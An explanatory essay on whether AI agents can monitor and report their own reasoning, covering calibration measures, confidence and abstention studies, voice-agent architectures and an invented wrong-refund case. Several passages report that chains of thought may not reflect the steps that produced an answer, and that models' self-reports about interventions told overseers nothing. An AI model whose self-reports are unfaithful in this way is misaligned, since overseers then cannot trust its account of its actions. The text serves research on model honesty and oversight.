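# Whether AI agents can monitor and report on their own reasoning, in text and in voice

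## What an agent can report about itself, and how text and voice agents are built

Psychologists use the word metacognition for a person's ability to assess and steer their own thinking. The assessment is called monitoring, and using it to steer is called control. A student is monitoring when she notices that she has not understood a page, and exercising control when she rereads it for that reason. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) survey attempts to find or build the same abilities in large language models, the systems behind chatbots and most AI agents. They found no settled definition. Much of the literature uses the word for any procedure in which a model reviews and revises its output, which is much looser than the psychologists' meaning.

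An AI agent will also talk about itself when asked. Anything it says about its own confidence, reasons, internal states or actions is a self-report, which may or may not be based on monitoring. Models learn from human writing, in which people often say how sure they are and why they did what they did, so a model can produce a plausible sentence of this kind without having assessed anything. Liu and colleagues describe the sceptical view that apparent metacognition in language models is only this imitation of human writing. Testing that view requires knowing which kind of self-report is at issue and how the agent works.

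### The parts of a model

A large language model is a neural network made of many simple units arranged in layers. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, until the network predicts text well. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and generates its reply one token at a time. Each incoming token becomes a list of numbers, which each layer transforms and passes to the next. The values a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. Activations change with the input, whereas weights normally stay the same from one conversation to the next.

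Activations can carry information that never appears in the reply. Researchers extract it with probes, usually small classifiers, each trained to read one piece of information from the activations. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from speech. The researchers asked Qwen2-Audio, a model that accepts sound, written questions about recordings, some of which did not contain the answer. They copied the model's activations at four layers chosen beforehand, before it produced the first token of its reply. They then fitted a simple regression to these activations to estimate what share of ten attempts the model would get wrong. The best of sixteen versions was moderately successful at identifying the unanswerable questions that the model would go on to answer anyway, though choosing the best version somewhat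 overstates the result. This is not a self-report, because the researchers extracted the information themselves, and it remains open whether the model could have put any of it into words.

A chain of thought, by contrast, is text that a model generates between the question and its final answer. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term "reasoning system" only for models that work this way. According to the glossary, the intermediate steps can make the answer more accurate and can indicate how the model reached it. However, the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer, and the user may not see them. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that in a deployed system, everything leading up to a self-report could be part of a hidden inner monologue.

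*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan towards goals, carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment with little or no human oversight. In practice, an agent is usually a language model plus software that lets it call tools, e.g. to check a calendar or send a payment.

### Four kinds of self-report

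When an agent says "I am 80% sure", this is usually taken to mean that about 80% of all the answers it gives with that figure are right. This match between stated confidence and accuracy is called calibration, and it is one of several measures of confidence. No single answer can refute the claim, because an agent that is 80% sure should be wrong one time in five. Liu and colleagues describe another reading, in which the statement should match the model's internal uncertainty, regardless of how often the model is right. The two readings can conflict when, for example, a model would give the same wrong answer every time. It shows no internal uncertainty, so "I am certain" would describe its state correctly but mislead the listener.

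"I chose this because it was cheaper" is a claim about a cause. It is true if the price influenced the choice, so that different prices might have led to a different one. An explanation can be sensible and fit the choice even if the reason it gives played no part in it. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) therefore examines whether a model's explanation is connected to the structure of its behaviour, which is visible only over many choices. Its benchmark starts from 500 problems, each built on a pair of profiles with four attributes, and restates every problem under five themes, with four prompt versions per theme.

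In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers instead set a model's reasons themselves. They trained it to decide on behalf of 100 characters, such as Gregor Samsa, who is buying a washing machine. Each character had a hidden set of five preference weights. In a separate context, the researchers asked the model what those preferences were, and they could check its answers because they had chosen the weights. They require a self-description to be accurate and to be caused by what it describes. A true statement that the model had learned separately, as a mere correlation, would meet only the first requirement.

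The causal condition matters most for reports of internal states ("I am thinking of the sea"), where there may be no outward behaviour to compare. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* requires a causal connection between the model's actual states and the content of the report. Its main example is temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. On this account, a model that infers its own temperature can count as introspecting in a lightweight sense. Liu and colleagues define introspection more strictly, as producing knowledge that originates in internal states and that outside observers cannot obtain. If a model infers its temperature from how wild its last paragraph was, anyone who reads the paragraph can do the same, so the stricter definition excludes the case. Checking a report of an internal state also requires some independent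 knowledge of that state, which generally means having access to the activations and, preferably, being able to change them.

"I checked your calendar" is much easier to verify. An agent checks a calendar by calling a tool, and the software that runs the call can record it. In OpenAI's *Realtime* reference, which documents the company's interface for voice agents, a conversation contains an item for each function call, with its name and arguments, and another for its output. Developers can also have the service write a trace of the whole session, but they can leave tracing off. If a complete log contains no calendar call, the report is false. The log shows that a call was made and what it returned, but not whether it was the right call to make. No check this simple exists for the other three kinds of report.

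One reply may contain several kinds of report, some more informative than others. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested eight models by intervening in their computation, or staging a sham intervention, and asking each model to report on it. The reports, which are what an overseer gets by simply asking a model what happened, carried no information about the intervention. In two of the eight models, however, the confidence attached to a report predicted somewhat better than chance whether the report was correct.

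### Three ways to build a voice agent

In a text agent, the question, the answer and any chain of thought are all text. A voice agent has to take in and produce speech, and designers have handled this in different ways.

The simplest way to build a voice agent is a cascade. A speech recogniser transcribes the caller's words, a text model reads the transcript, reasons, calls any tools it needs and writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads the reply aloud. The survey *When Large Language Models Meet Speech* (2025) gives ease of building as the main advantage. The drawbacks are that each step adds delay and that early mistakes carry into later steps. Nesterenko and colleagues found that their recogniser had transcribed "Monterey" as "Ontario" and "Khanbaliq" as "Can Balik", and the text model had only the transcript to work from. The transcript doesn't show which words were unclear unless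 the recogniser also passes on its alternative guesses, which the survey describes as an option.

All of a cascade's reasoning takes place in the text model. The operator can read that model's chain of thought if it writes one and the supplier exposes it, but the caller hears only the reply. The operator can also keep the transcript. OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide recommends cascades to developers who want a durable record or checks between stages.

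An end-to-end speech model feeds audio into the same network that produces the answer. An audio encoder, itself a neural network, turns the recording into a sequence of lists of numbers. A projection layer converts these lists to the size the text model uses for its tokens, and the text model, or backbone, processes them much as it would process text. *AudioChatLlama* (2023), an early and simple example, left every weight of a finished chat model, Llama 2, unchanged and trained only the audio encoder, which had to learn to turn sound into input that Llama 2 could respond to as it would to a text prompt.

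Most models of this type still answer in text, as *A Survey on Speech Large Language Models for Understanding* (2024) notes. Those that speak generate speech tokens, small units of encoded sound that a decoder turns into a waveform. They usually write the words first. *STITCH* (Chiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, GLM-4-Voice, which alternates between 13 text tokens and 26 speech tokens, enough speech for about two seconds of audio. The text tokens are a transcript of what the model is about to say, with no additional reasoning.

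The reasoning in an end-to-end model therefore happens mostly in the activations of the backbone, which nobody can read without a probe or a similar instrument. The architecture does not include a written or otherwise explicit reasoning step, though developers can add one and some products now have one. The operator also has no reliable record of how the model interpreted the caller's speech, because the transcript comes from a separate recogniser. OpenAI's *Realtime* reference advises developers to treat that transcript as "a rough guide". OpenAI's *Transcribing User Audio with a Separate Realtime Request* (2025) gives an example in which the transcript contained "I had otoo accident" but the voice model correctly replied about an auto accident.

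End-to-end models appear to differ in how much they work from the sound itself. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) compared two of them with cascades built on the same text backbones. Ultravox behaved almost identically to its cascade, as though it transcribed the speech internally and reasoned from the transcript, while Qwen2-Audio behaved quite differently from its own. The study also found that current models retain information about how something was said but fail to use it. An end-to-end architecture alone is therefore not enough to infer that a model's answer will reflect uncertainty about the sound.

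An agent can also use one part for reasoning and another for talking. In the thinker-talker design, a thinker receives the speech and generates text, and a talker converts that text, or the thinker's internal representation of it, into speech tokens. Chiang and colleagues point out that in existing systems the thinker's text is only the wording of the reply, so builders who want silent reasoning have to add it. In a looser version of the split, a voice model holds the conversation while a separate backend does the work. OpenAI's *Voice agents* guide lists this as an option alongside the single voice model and the cascade.

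When such a system reasons in text, the developer who runs the reasoning part can read whatever it writes out. The caller hears the speaking part, which may have only as much of the reasoning as the other part has passed to it. If she asks "why?", the accuracy of the answer depends a good deal on whether her question reaches the part that made the decision or the speaking part composes an answer by itself.

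### A wrong refund

An invented case brings the kinds of report and the designs together. A caller tells a shop's voice agent that the shop has overcharged her by fifty dollars. The agent hears "fifteen", refunds fifteen dollars and announces that the matter is settled. She asks how sure it was of the amount, and why it did what it did. The agent's reply contains one self-report of each kind:

| What the agent says | Kind | What would make it true | What a check would need |
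|---|---|---|---|
| "I was about 90% sure I heard you correctly." | Confidence | Amounts heard with that confidence are right about nine times in ten | Many calls with known amounts |
| "I refunded fifteen because that is what you asked for." | Reason | The figure it took from her words determined the refund | Repeated runs with the spoken amount changed |
| "I did consider that you might have said fifty." | Internal state | "Fifty" was a live candidate in its processing at the time, and that caused the report | Access to the activations |
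| "The refund has gone to your card." | Action | The payment went through | The log |

The stated reason is wrong about what the caller asked for, which was fifty, but it may be entirely correct about why the agent acted, since the agent used the figure it had. The 90% confidence is also ambiguous, because it could refer to whether the agent heard the number correctly or to its decision to pay once the number was settled.

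In a cascade, the text model would have received "fifteen", with no sign in the transcript that it might be wrong. It could have considered "fifty" only if the recogniser had passed on an alternative or if other evidence, such as the invoice, supported it. An operator who kept the recording could compare it with the transcript and trace the mistake to the recogniser.

With an end-to-end model, the records may be more confusing. The separate recogniser could well have got "fifty" right, so the operator would see a correct transcript next to a refund of fifteen. The operator could not tell from the log whether the voice model misheard her or heard her correctly and entered the wrong refund amount. In a split system, the speaking part might have misheard and passed "fifteen" along. The reasoning part could then accurately explain its decision without having any information about where the error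 arose.

An agent that monitored its own hearing could have asked "fifty or fifteen?" before it paid, which would be metacognitive control. An agent can also ask the same question because of a script. OpenAI's transcription guide includes sample instructions that require an insurance agent to repeat back and confirm all the details it collects from a caller. Such a rule would probably have caught the mistake here, but confirming every amount is no evidence that an agent can tell a clear "fifty" from a doubtful one.

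## Metacognitive monitoring: whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones

An agent that asked "fifty or fifteen?" only when it had probably misheard would need an internal sign of trouble that appeared more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Psychologists' standard account of how such signs work comes from a 1990 paper on human memory by Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens, which splits thinking into two levels. The object level does the task, such as recalling a name, while the meta-level tracks how the task is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, and control is the meta-level starting, continuing or stopping the object level's work.

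*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) presents a benchmark for language models based on one consequence of this account, that monitoring and control can each occur without the other. A student who senses that an answer is wrong but hands it in anyway is monitoring without control. Leaving every question blank, easy or hard, is control without monitoring. Both are also distinct from accuracy. Two models might each get 70 out of 100 questions right, but only one of them can identify most of its 30 mistakes. A user of that model can check the doubtful answers and rely on the rest, whereas a user of the other has to check every answer or risk relying on wrong ones.

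According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the evidence for monitoring and the evidence for control differ in strength, because a model may have information about the quality of its answer without reliably acting on it. Any test therefore has to make clear whether it measures monitoring or control.

### Calibration error, AUROC and meta-d′

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated confidence departs from accuracy. The researcher sorts a model's answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

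ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

A model can score well on this without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, so researchers also report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of right answers above a confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers above it, for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

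AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (right answers × wrong answers)

The AUROC measures metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A score of 1 means that every right answer gets higher confidence than every wrong one, and a score of 0.5 is what you would expect if confidence were assigned at random.

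If Model A gets 70 of 100 answers right and assigns 90% confidence to each, all its answers fall into one bin, with a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.70, so its calibration error is 0.20. Its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence, so its AUROC is 0.50.

Model B assigns 80% confidence to 70 of its answers, of which 60 are right, and 40% to the other 30, of which 10 are right. Accuracy is 0.857 in the first bin, 0.057 above the stated confidence, and 0.333 in the second, 0.067 below it. Weighting these gaps by 0.7 and 0.3 gives a calibration error of 0.06. For the AUROC, pairing each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones gives 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,200 of them, the wrong answer does in 100, and the two tie in 800. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,200 + 400) ÷ 2,100, or 0.76.

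Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that a model can have no calibration error and still have no sensitivity. Model C, which gives 70% confidence every time, is an example. The table also includes the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), which gets worse with both calibration error and lack of sensitivity.

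| Model | What it says | Calibration error (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | "90%" every time | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| B | "80%" or "40%" | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| C | "70%" every time | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.21 |

Anyone who knows Model A's record can turn Model A into Model C by reading each "90%" as "70%". Temperature scaling, a more general correction of this sort, divides a model's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The researcher picks the constant that gives the lowest calibration error on a separate set of questions. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) argues that temperature scaling cannot count as a metacognitive improvement because the model itself stays the same. Relabelling also leaves the AUROC unchanged if it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence.

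The AUROC also rises with skill at the task, which is a weakness in a measure of self-monitoring. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, explains why this happens. Suppose an observer judges whether statements are true, and each statement produces a reading on a noisy internal scale. True statements tend to give higher readings than false ones, but the two groups overlap. The distance between their averages, measured in units of the noise, is called d′ ("d-prime"). An ideal observer answers "true" when the reading is above the midpoint between the averages, and is more confident the further the reading is from that midpoint. Its confidence therefore uses all the information behind its answer. With a d′ of 1, this observer is right 69% of the time and has an AUROC of about 0.66. With a d′ of 2, it is right 84% of the time and has an AUROC of about 0.80. The AUROC is higher in the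 second case even though the observer monitors itself perfectly in both.

Meta-d′, which Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced in 2012, corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the answers, and a lower ratio means that some of that evidence was lost. The ratio can exceed 1 if the observer gains more evidence after answering. The method assumes a two-way choice and a particular kind of noise, and it needs a fair number of errors. Most studies of language models report the AUROC instead, so comparisons between models of very different accuracy need care. Cacioli describes an earlier study of his that computed M-ratios for four small open-weight models over 224,000 trials. The ranking by M-ratio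 was the exact reverse of the ranking by accuracy.

### The model's report and an outsider's estimate

All these measures work on any number attached to an answer, whether or not the model reported it. Verbalised confidence is a self-report, but a researcher reads the probability that the model gave to the words of its answer from the model's outputs. The results of the probes described earlier aren't self-reports either.

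Semantic entropy is also an outsider's estimate. The researcher asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −(sum over groups of p × log p)

where p is each group's share of the answers. If ten attempts at the capital of Australia produce "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and other phrases with the same meaning, there is one group and the entropy is zero. Five answers of "Canberra" and five of "Sydney" give an entropy of 0.69, using natural logarithms. The model assesses nothing in this procedure. A model that makes the same mistake every time also has zero entropy.

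P(True) is harder to classify. The researcher shows the model a question and the answer it gave, and asks whether the answer is true. In the original version, which Saurav Kadavath and colleagues published in 2022 and which started much of this research, the score is the probability that the model gives to the word "True". The model evaluates its own answer, but an outsider reads off the probability, so this version belongs with the outsider's estimates. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a kind of verbalised confidence, a number that the model itself reports in a second step.

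### How good stated confidence is

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues compared models' stated confidence with the probabilities they assigned to the same answers. They gave 1,000 four-option factual questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. For each answer, they recorded the probability of the chosen option, corrected by temperature scaling. Separately, they showed the model its answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Calibration error was 0.16 to 0.27 for the stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for the corrected probabilities.

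The comparison favors the probabilities because only they had been corrected. Without the correction, their calibration error was 0.24 to 0.39, which was worse than that of the stated confidence in three of the four models. When the researchers also corrected the stated confidence, its error fell to about 0.03 or less. So the models' poor calibration came mostly from how they used the scale, and an outsider could correct it. Such a correction does not remove the difference in AUROC, which was 0.53 to 0.60 for stated confidence, only a little better than chance, and 0.63 to 0.75 for the probabilities.

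Meyer and colleagues got much better results from newer models. They asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for short answers to trivia questions, with a confidence figure in the same reply. After they checked the marking by hand, 99 questions remained, and the AUROC of the stated confidence was 0.956 for DeepSeek and 0.937 for Sonnet. Asking afterwards, in the P(True) style, gave 0.920 for DeepSeek and 0.959 for Sonnet. The researchers also drew three more answers to each question and used agreement with the original answer as an outsider's estimate, a simpler relative of semantic entropy. Its AUROC was lower, at 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. All three extra answers agreed with the original in four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight.

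The main reason for caution is that each model gave only eight or nine wrong answers, so moving one or two of them would shift the AUROC noticeably. Kumaran and colleagues also used a different task, with harder questions and wrong options designed to look plausible, and their models got about a third of the questions wrong. The two studies are compatible if stated confidence is good at flagging occasional gaps in knowledge on an easy quiz but poor at separating near-misses from right answers on hard material. Alternatively, the newer models may simply be better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

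Even when the answer is fixed, a model's stated confidence depends on how one asks for it. Meyer and colleagues asked again in two other ways, as a probability of being right on a scale of 0 to 100 and as a probability of being wrong. The confidence moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8 purely because of the wording, which would matter if an operator had set the agent to act only above that threshold. Cacioli cites a finding by Dai that measured sensitivity differs substantially between a 0 to 20 scale and a 0 to 100 scale, because models tend to give round numbers.

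Marking errors can also distort the results, because a confident right answer that is marked wrong looks the same as overconfidence. The automatic marking in Meyer and colleagues' study put DeepSeek's accuracy at 0.86, and their corrections raised it to 0.91. One of the official answers was wrong about how many Grand Slam titles Jimmy Connors had won.

Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each of a large set of mathematics problems from three small open-weight models that write a long chain of thought before answering. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers also clustered at the top of the scale. The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with an existing method that rewards right answers and subtracts the squared gap between confidence and outcome. Calibration error fell during training, but the AUROC did not rise. The trained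 model's accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on a second benchmark, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their explanation is that this kind of training can reward only the outputs a model produces. If a model almost never reports 20% confidence, it gets almost no training signal that 20% would have received a higher reward on a question it answered wrong. It can still lower its calibration error by shifting between a few high values, which is roughly the change from Model A to Model C.

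Wang and colleagues therefore add a stage before the reward training, in which the model learns from examples spread evenly over the scale. The target for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the outcome of that response (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If a model solves a problem in 20 of 50 attempts, its right answers get a target of 0.7 and its wrong ones 0.2, so the average target still equals the success rate of 0.4. Across 16 benchmarks and five training methods, this stage improved calibration and discrimination while accuracy stayed about the same. Training can therefore improve monitoring, but a low calibration error after training is not enough to show that it has.

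### Delegating, withdrawing and abstaining

A model's stated confidence may only imitate human writing, so Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, does not ask for it. His method comes from research on animals, which cannot report their confidence but can decline a test when they are unsure. If most of the trials an animal declines are ones it would have failed, it must be using some information about its own chances of success.

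In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model first takes a test of science or general-knowledge questions, which shows what it can answer. It then joins an invented teammate, whose record on earlier questions is in the prompt. For each question after that, the model either answers or passes it to the teammate, and the aim is for the team to get as many right as possible. A model that can assess its own chances should pass the teammate the questions it got wrong in the first test.

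Most recent models showed some ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Ackerman measured how strongly a model's decision to answer a question correlated with whether it had earlier got that question right, after removing the part that visible features of the question could explain. The strongest correlation among 17 models and four sets of questions was 0.3, where 1 would be perfect. For models that disclose their token probabilities, he could also compare the decision to answer with the model's uncertainty in the first test, measured by the spread of those probabilities. This comparison is fairer because it does not penalise a model for being confidently mistaken. The best model's correlation was nearly 0.5.

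The practical benefit was small. A model that combined knowledge of itself with knowledge of its teammate could score higher than either would alone, but only Claude Sonnet 3.5 did so, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. OpenAI's models tended not to delegate, in some cases even to a teammate with a perfect record, so a poor result in this game can reflect a tendency to answer as much as a lack of self-knowledge.

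Cacioli's battery uses a more direct choice. In it, 20 models answered 524 items in six areas. After most answers, the model chose whether to keep or withdraw the answer, and whether to bet on it. The main score, the withdraw delta, is the share of wrong answers the model withdraws minus the share of right answers it withdraws. If Model B withdrew everything it had marked "40%", it would withdraw 20 of its 30 wrong answers and 10 of its 70 right ones, for a delta of 52 percentage points. For a yes-or-no signal like this, the AUROC is one half plus half the delta, which again gives 0.76. The highest average in the battery, 39 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.70.

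Eight models had an average delta of at least 15 points. Five others, including four versions of Gemini, kept almost all their answers, right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 answered nearly everything correctly but then withdrew more than 90% of its answers. Results also varied widely by subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6's delta ranged from 8 points on a learning task to 93 on comparisons of magnitude. On six trick items, 17 of the 20 models got every answer wrong, yet kept and bet on all of them.

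Some models kept every answer, which Cacioli describes as consistent with monitoring without control. It is equally consistent with no monitoring, because a model that could not tell which answers were wrong would also keep them all. The groups are also fragile, because moving the cut-offs by five points reclassifies about half of the models, and each model answered each item only once.

Cacioli calls the rankings by accuracy and by sensitivity "largely inverted" in the abstract, but reports a correlation of 0.16 between them, which is close to no relationship. It is safer to conclude that accuracy is a poor guide to how well a model monitors itself. Size is not a much better guide. On the task designed to test calibration, sensitivity fell with size among the Qwen models, rose among the GPT-5.4 models and stayed level among the Gemma models. Ackerman found that newer models generally did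 better in his game, but these results suggest that we should not expect that trend in every model family.

Neither study shows that confidence causes the choice. Something else, such as the topic, could influence both. Kumaran and colleagues tried to settle this by adding a fifth option, to abstain, to the same 1,000 questions. GPT-4o abstained 57% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 64% to 69%. Its corrected probability from the earlier round, which had no such option, was a far better predictor of whether it would abstain than the question's difficulty or topic. GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when that probability was about 77%. Its stated confidence was almost as good a predictor. In all four models, the two measures together predicted abstention better than either did alone, even though stated confidence was the poorer guide to whether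 the answer was right.

The researchers then averaged Gemma's activations separately over 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence cases, and added the difference between the two averages to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model worked on new questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without any intervention, 66.5% at the strongest setting in the low-confidence direction, and 7.0% at the strongest setting in the high-confidence direction. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59% at the low-confidence extreme and 54% at the high-confidence extreme, as one would expect of a model pushed into answering questions it was less sure of.

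This is good evidence that something in the activations drives abstention, but weaker evidence that it is confidence. The researchers defined a high-confidence case as one in which the model gave its best answer a much higher probability than it gave to abstaining. The direction they extracted may therefore include a general tendency to abstain or not, and adding it would then change the abstention rate regardless of the model's confidence. In their statistical analysis, shifts in confidence account for about two-thirds of the effect, and a change in the rule for using confidence accounts for a quarter. But the measure of confidence also includes the probability of abstaining, so the analysis cannot fully separate the two.

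In the final round, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, and varied the threshold. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they followed the instruction loosely. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it abstained half the time even at a threshold of 46%. Gemma almost ignored the instruction until the researchers reworded it. An agent told to "ask if you are less than 80% sure" may therefore start asking at a different level of confidence.

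### From noticing to acting

Abstaining is a limited form of control, because the experimenter offers the model the option. Agents often have to decide for themselves to check a result or try again. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, tested whether models do this without prompting. They asked nine models for a confidence score before solving each of 100 problems, telling them not to work anything out yet, and for another score afterwards. Accuracy generally rose with both scores. For GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the later score had an AUROC of 0.87 but a calibration error of 0.41. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 met the researchers' standard for both measures.

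Cao and colleagues then compared confidence with the length of the model's reasoning, since models that used their confidence to allocate effort might reason longer when it was low. They found no consistent pattern of this kind. Anthropic's models tended to reason more briefly when they were confident, but several open-weight models reasoned longer. They conclude that the models do not use the information they have about their own chances of success.

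However, length is an imperfect measure of control. In Nelson and Narens's account, a person who has no feeling of knowing an answer may exercise control by stopping the search early. Similarly, a model that writes little about a problem it cannot solve may be sensibly saving effort. The finding is better read as evidence that models differ in how they spend effort on doubtful problems.

Cao and colleagues built such a policy outside the model to measure how much it would help. A small classifier, trained on Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for 100 other problems, decides after each attempt whether to accept the answer or have the model try again. For each new attempt, the model receives the earlier answers, their scores and the reasons for the scores, but not the earlier reasoning. At the end, a separate call to the model picks one of the attempts. On 1,859 questions in science, coding and visual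 reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per question. Making four attempts at every question and choosing among them reached 53.7%.

Part of this gain would have come from any system that allowed retries. In a smaller trial on 100 questions, the full system scored 47.0%, and a version that retried at random with the same number of attempts scored 45.7%, a difference much smaller than the margin of error. The distribution of the gains is better evidence for using confidence. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% where the model's initial confidence was low, and fell from 67% to 64% where it was high. Low confidence identified the problems worth retrying, although those problems also had the most room for improvement.

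Cacioli also tested a decision the model makes before answering. It could answer directly for full credit, take a hint first for half credit, or decline for a quarter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both good at withdrawing wrong answers, answered directly 98.6% of the time. Cacioli counts this as monitoring without regulation. But taking a hint raises the expected score only when the chance of being right without it is below about one half, and Sonnet's average score on the task was 0.91. Even a model that knew its chances perfectly would have answered nearly all the questions directly.

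These results conflict less than their titles suggest. Kumaran and colleagues found that models use confidence when the prompt gives them an alternative to answering, and Cao and colleagues found that models do not reliably put more work into problems they are unsure about without being prompted to. Agents should therefore have an explicit option to ask, check or hand over the task, and software outside the model may be better at enforcing it.

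### Monitoring the reasoning itself

Confidence in an answer is a judgement about a result, but an agent on a long task also needs to track its process, including which step went wrong, how much work is left, and whether it is repeating itself. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) notes that the usual remedies, in which a model reflects on its output and retries, tend to revise one local answer without regulating the whole run.

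A convenient test would be to ask a model how long it had reasoned and compare its estimate with the exact token count. Because a model could guess that hard problems take longer, as they usually do, its estimate would also have to be more accurate than one based on the question alone. Cao and colleagues measured how reasoning length varies with confidence, but they did not ask the models to estimate that length, so their data don't show whether a model can report it.

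Their data do bear on a related question, whether a model's confidence reflects the particular reasoning it has just produced. If it does, several attempts at one problem should receive different scores, and the sound attempts should score higher. The scores barely differed between attempts at the same problem, with a typical spread of 0.048, against 0.270 between problems. In the 100-question trial, choosing the attempt with the highest confidence gave 44.0% accuracy, the same as the first attempt alone, although at least one of four attempts was right for 53% of the questions. The model's confidence seems to have depended mostly on the problem and hardly at all on the attempt. However, the model could see its earlier scores when it began each new attempt, which could have pulled the later scores towards them.

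Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman gave the model a question it had answered in the earlier test, told it that its answer was wrong without showing the answer, and asked for a different one. To comply, the model has to work out what it would have answered and avoid it. Because models sometimes change their answers for no reason, Ackerman compared the results with a neutral version in which the model was told that its earlier response had been "lost in transmission".

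Many models changed their answers more often in the real game than in the neutral one, but some may have done so by picking implausible options or answering more erratically. To check for this, Ackerman looked at whether the new answer was the model's second choice from the first test, and whether its probabilities had become more spread out. Only the results of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini passed these checks on both sets of questions. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. A model choosing at random among four options would have changed 75% of the time, more than any of them did. If these models have any ability to anticipate an answer, it is weak, and it did not go together with success in the Delegate Game.

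### Questions that look hard to anyone

Much of this evidence has a simpler explanation. Some questions look hard to anyone because they are technical, obscure or oddly specific. A model that had learned which kinds of question people get wrong could be less confident about those, often correctly, without assessing its own processing. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* points out that psychologists treat a statistical match between reports and performance as the sign of monitoring, but that rules of thumb can produce the same match.

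Ackerman tried to remove this influence by controlling for each question's topic, length and answer type and, for the science questions, how hard human experts had rated it. For some models he also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. The correlations of up to 0.3 and nearly 0.5 were measured after these adjustments, so apparent difficulty does not fully explain when models delegate. It still explains a good deal, since the visible features were often at least as strongly related to delegation as the model's own record was. These features could also mislead models, several of which delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions.

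Kumaran and colleagues measured difficulty by giving each question to GPT-4o 20 times, with the options in a different order each time. For GPT-4o, this measures its own average success and gives little information about how hard the question is for others. For the other models, it is closer to what the objection requires, because it is a different system's record on the same questions. Once the analysis included DeepSeek's and Qwen's own confidence, GPT-4o's record no longer reliably predicted when they would abstain. It still predicted when Gemma would abstain, though less strongly than Gemma's own confidence did.

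The researchers also tested when confidence appears in Gemma's activations. At the end of the question, before the model had seen the options, a probe could recover neither its stated confidence nor its corrected probability. Just before the answer, a probe could account for 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in corrected probability. The confidence therefore did not come from the wording of the question. But it may have come from the options, which anyone can read, and a choice between four plausible names may look difficult to every reader.

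The evidence suggests that current text models have some information about their own chances of being right, beyond the obvious features of the question, but that they mix it with guesses about what people in general find hard. To show that this information is about the model itself, researchers would need questions that look equally hard from outside but that one model can answer and another cannot. Each model's confidence would then have to match its own record on those questions. This is close to the test for introspection in the strict sense.

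## Introspection: whether a model knows its own states in a way an observer does not

In the strict sense, a model introspects only if the state it reports causes the report, and does so in a way that gives the model an advantage over an observer who has the same outside evidence, such as the prompt and the reply. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that privileged access determines whether a report depends on states that observers cannot see or on inference from public evidence.

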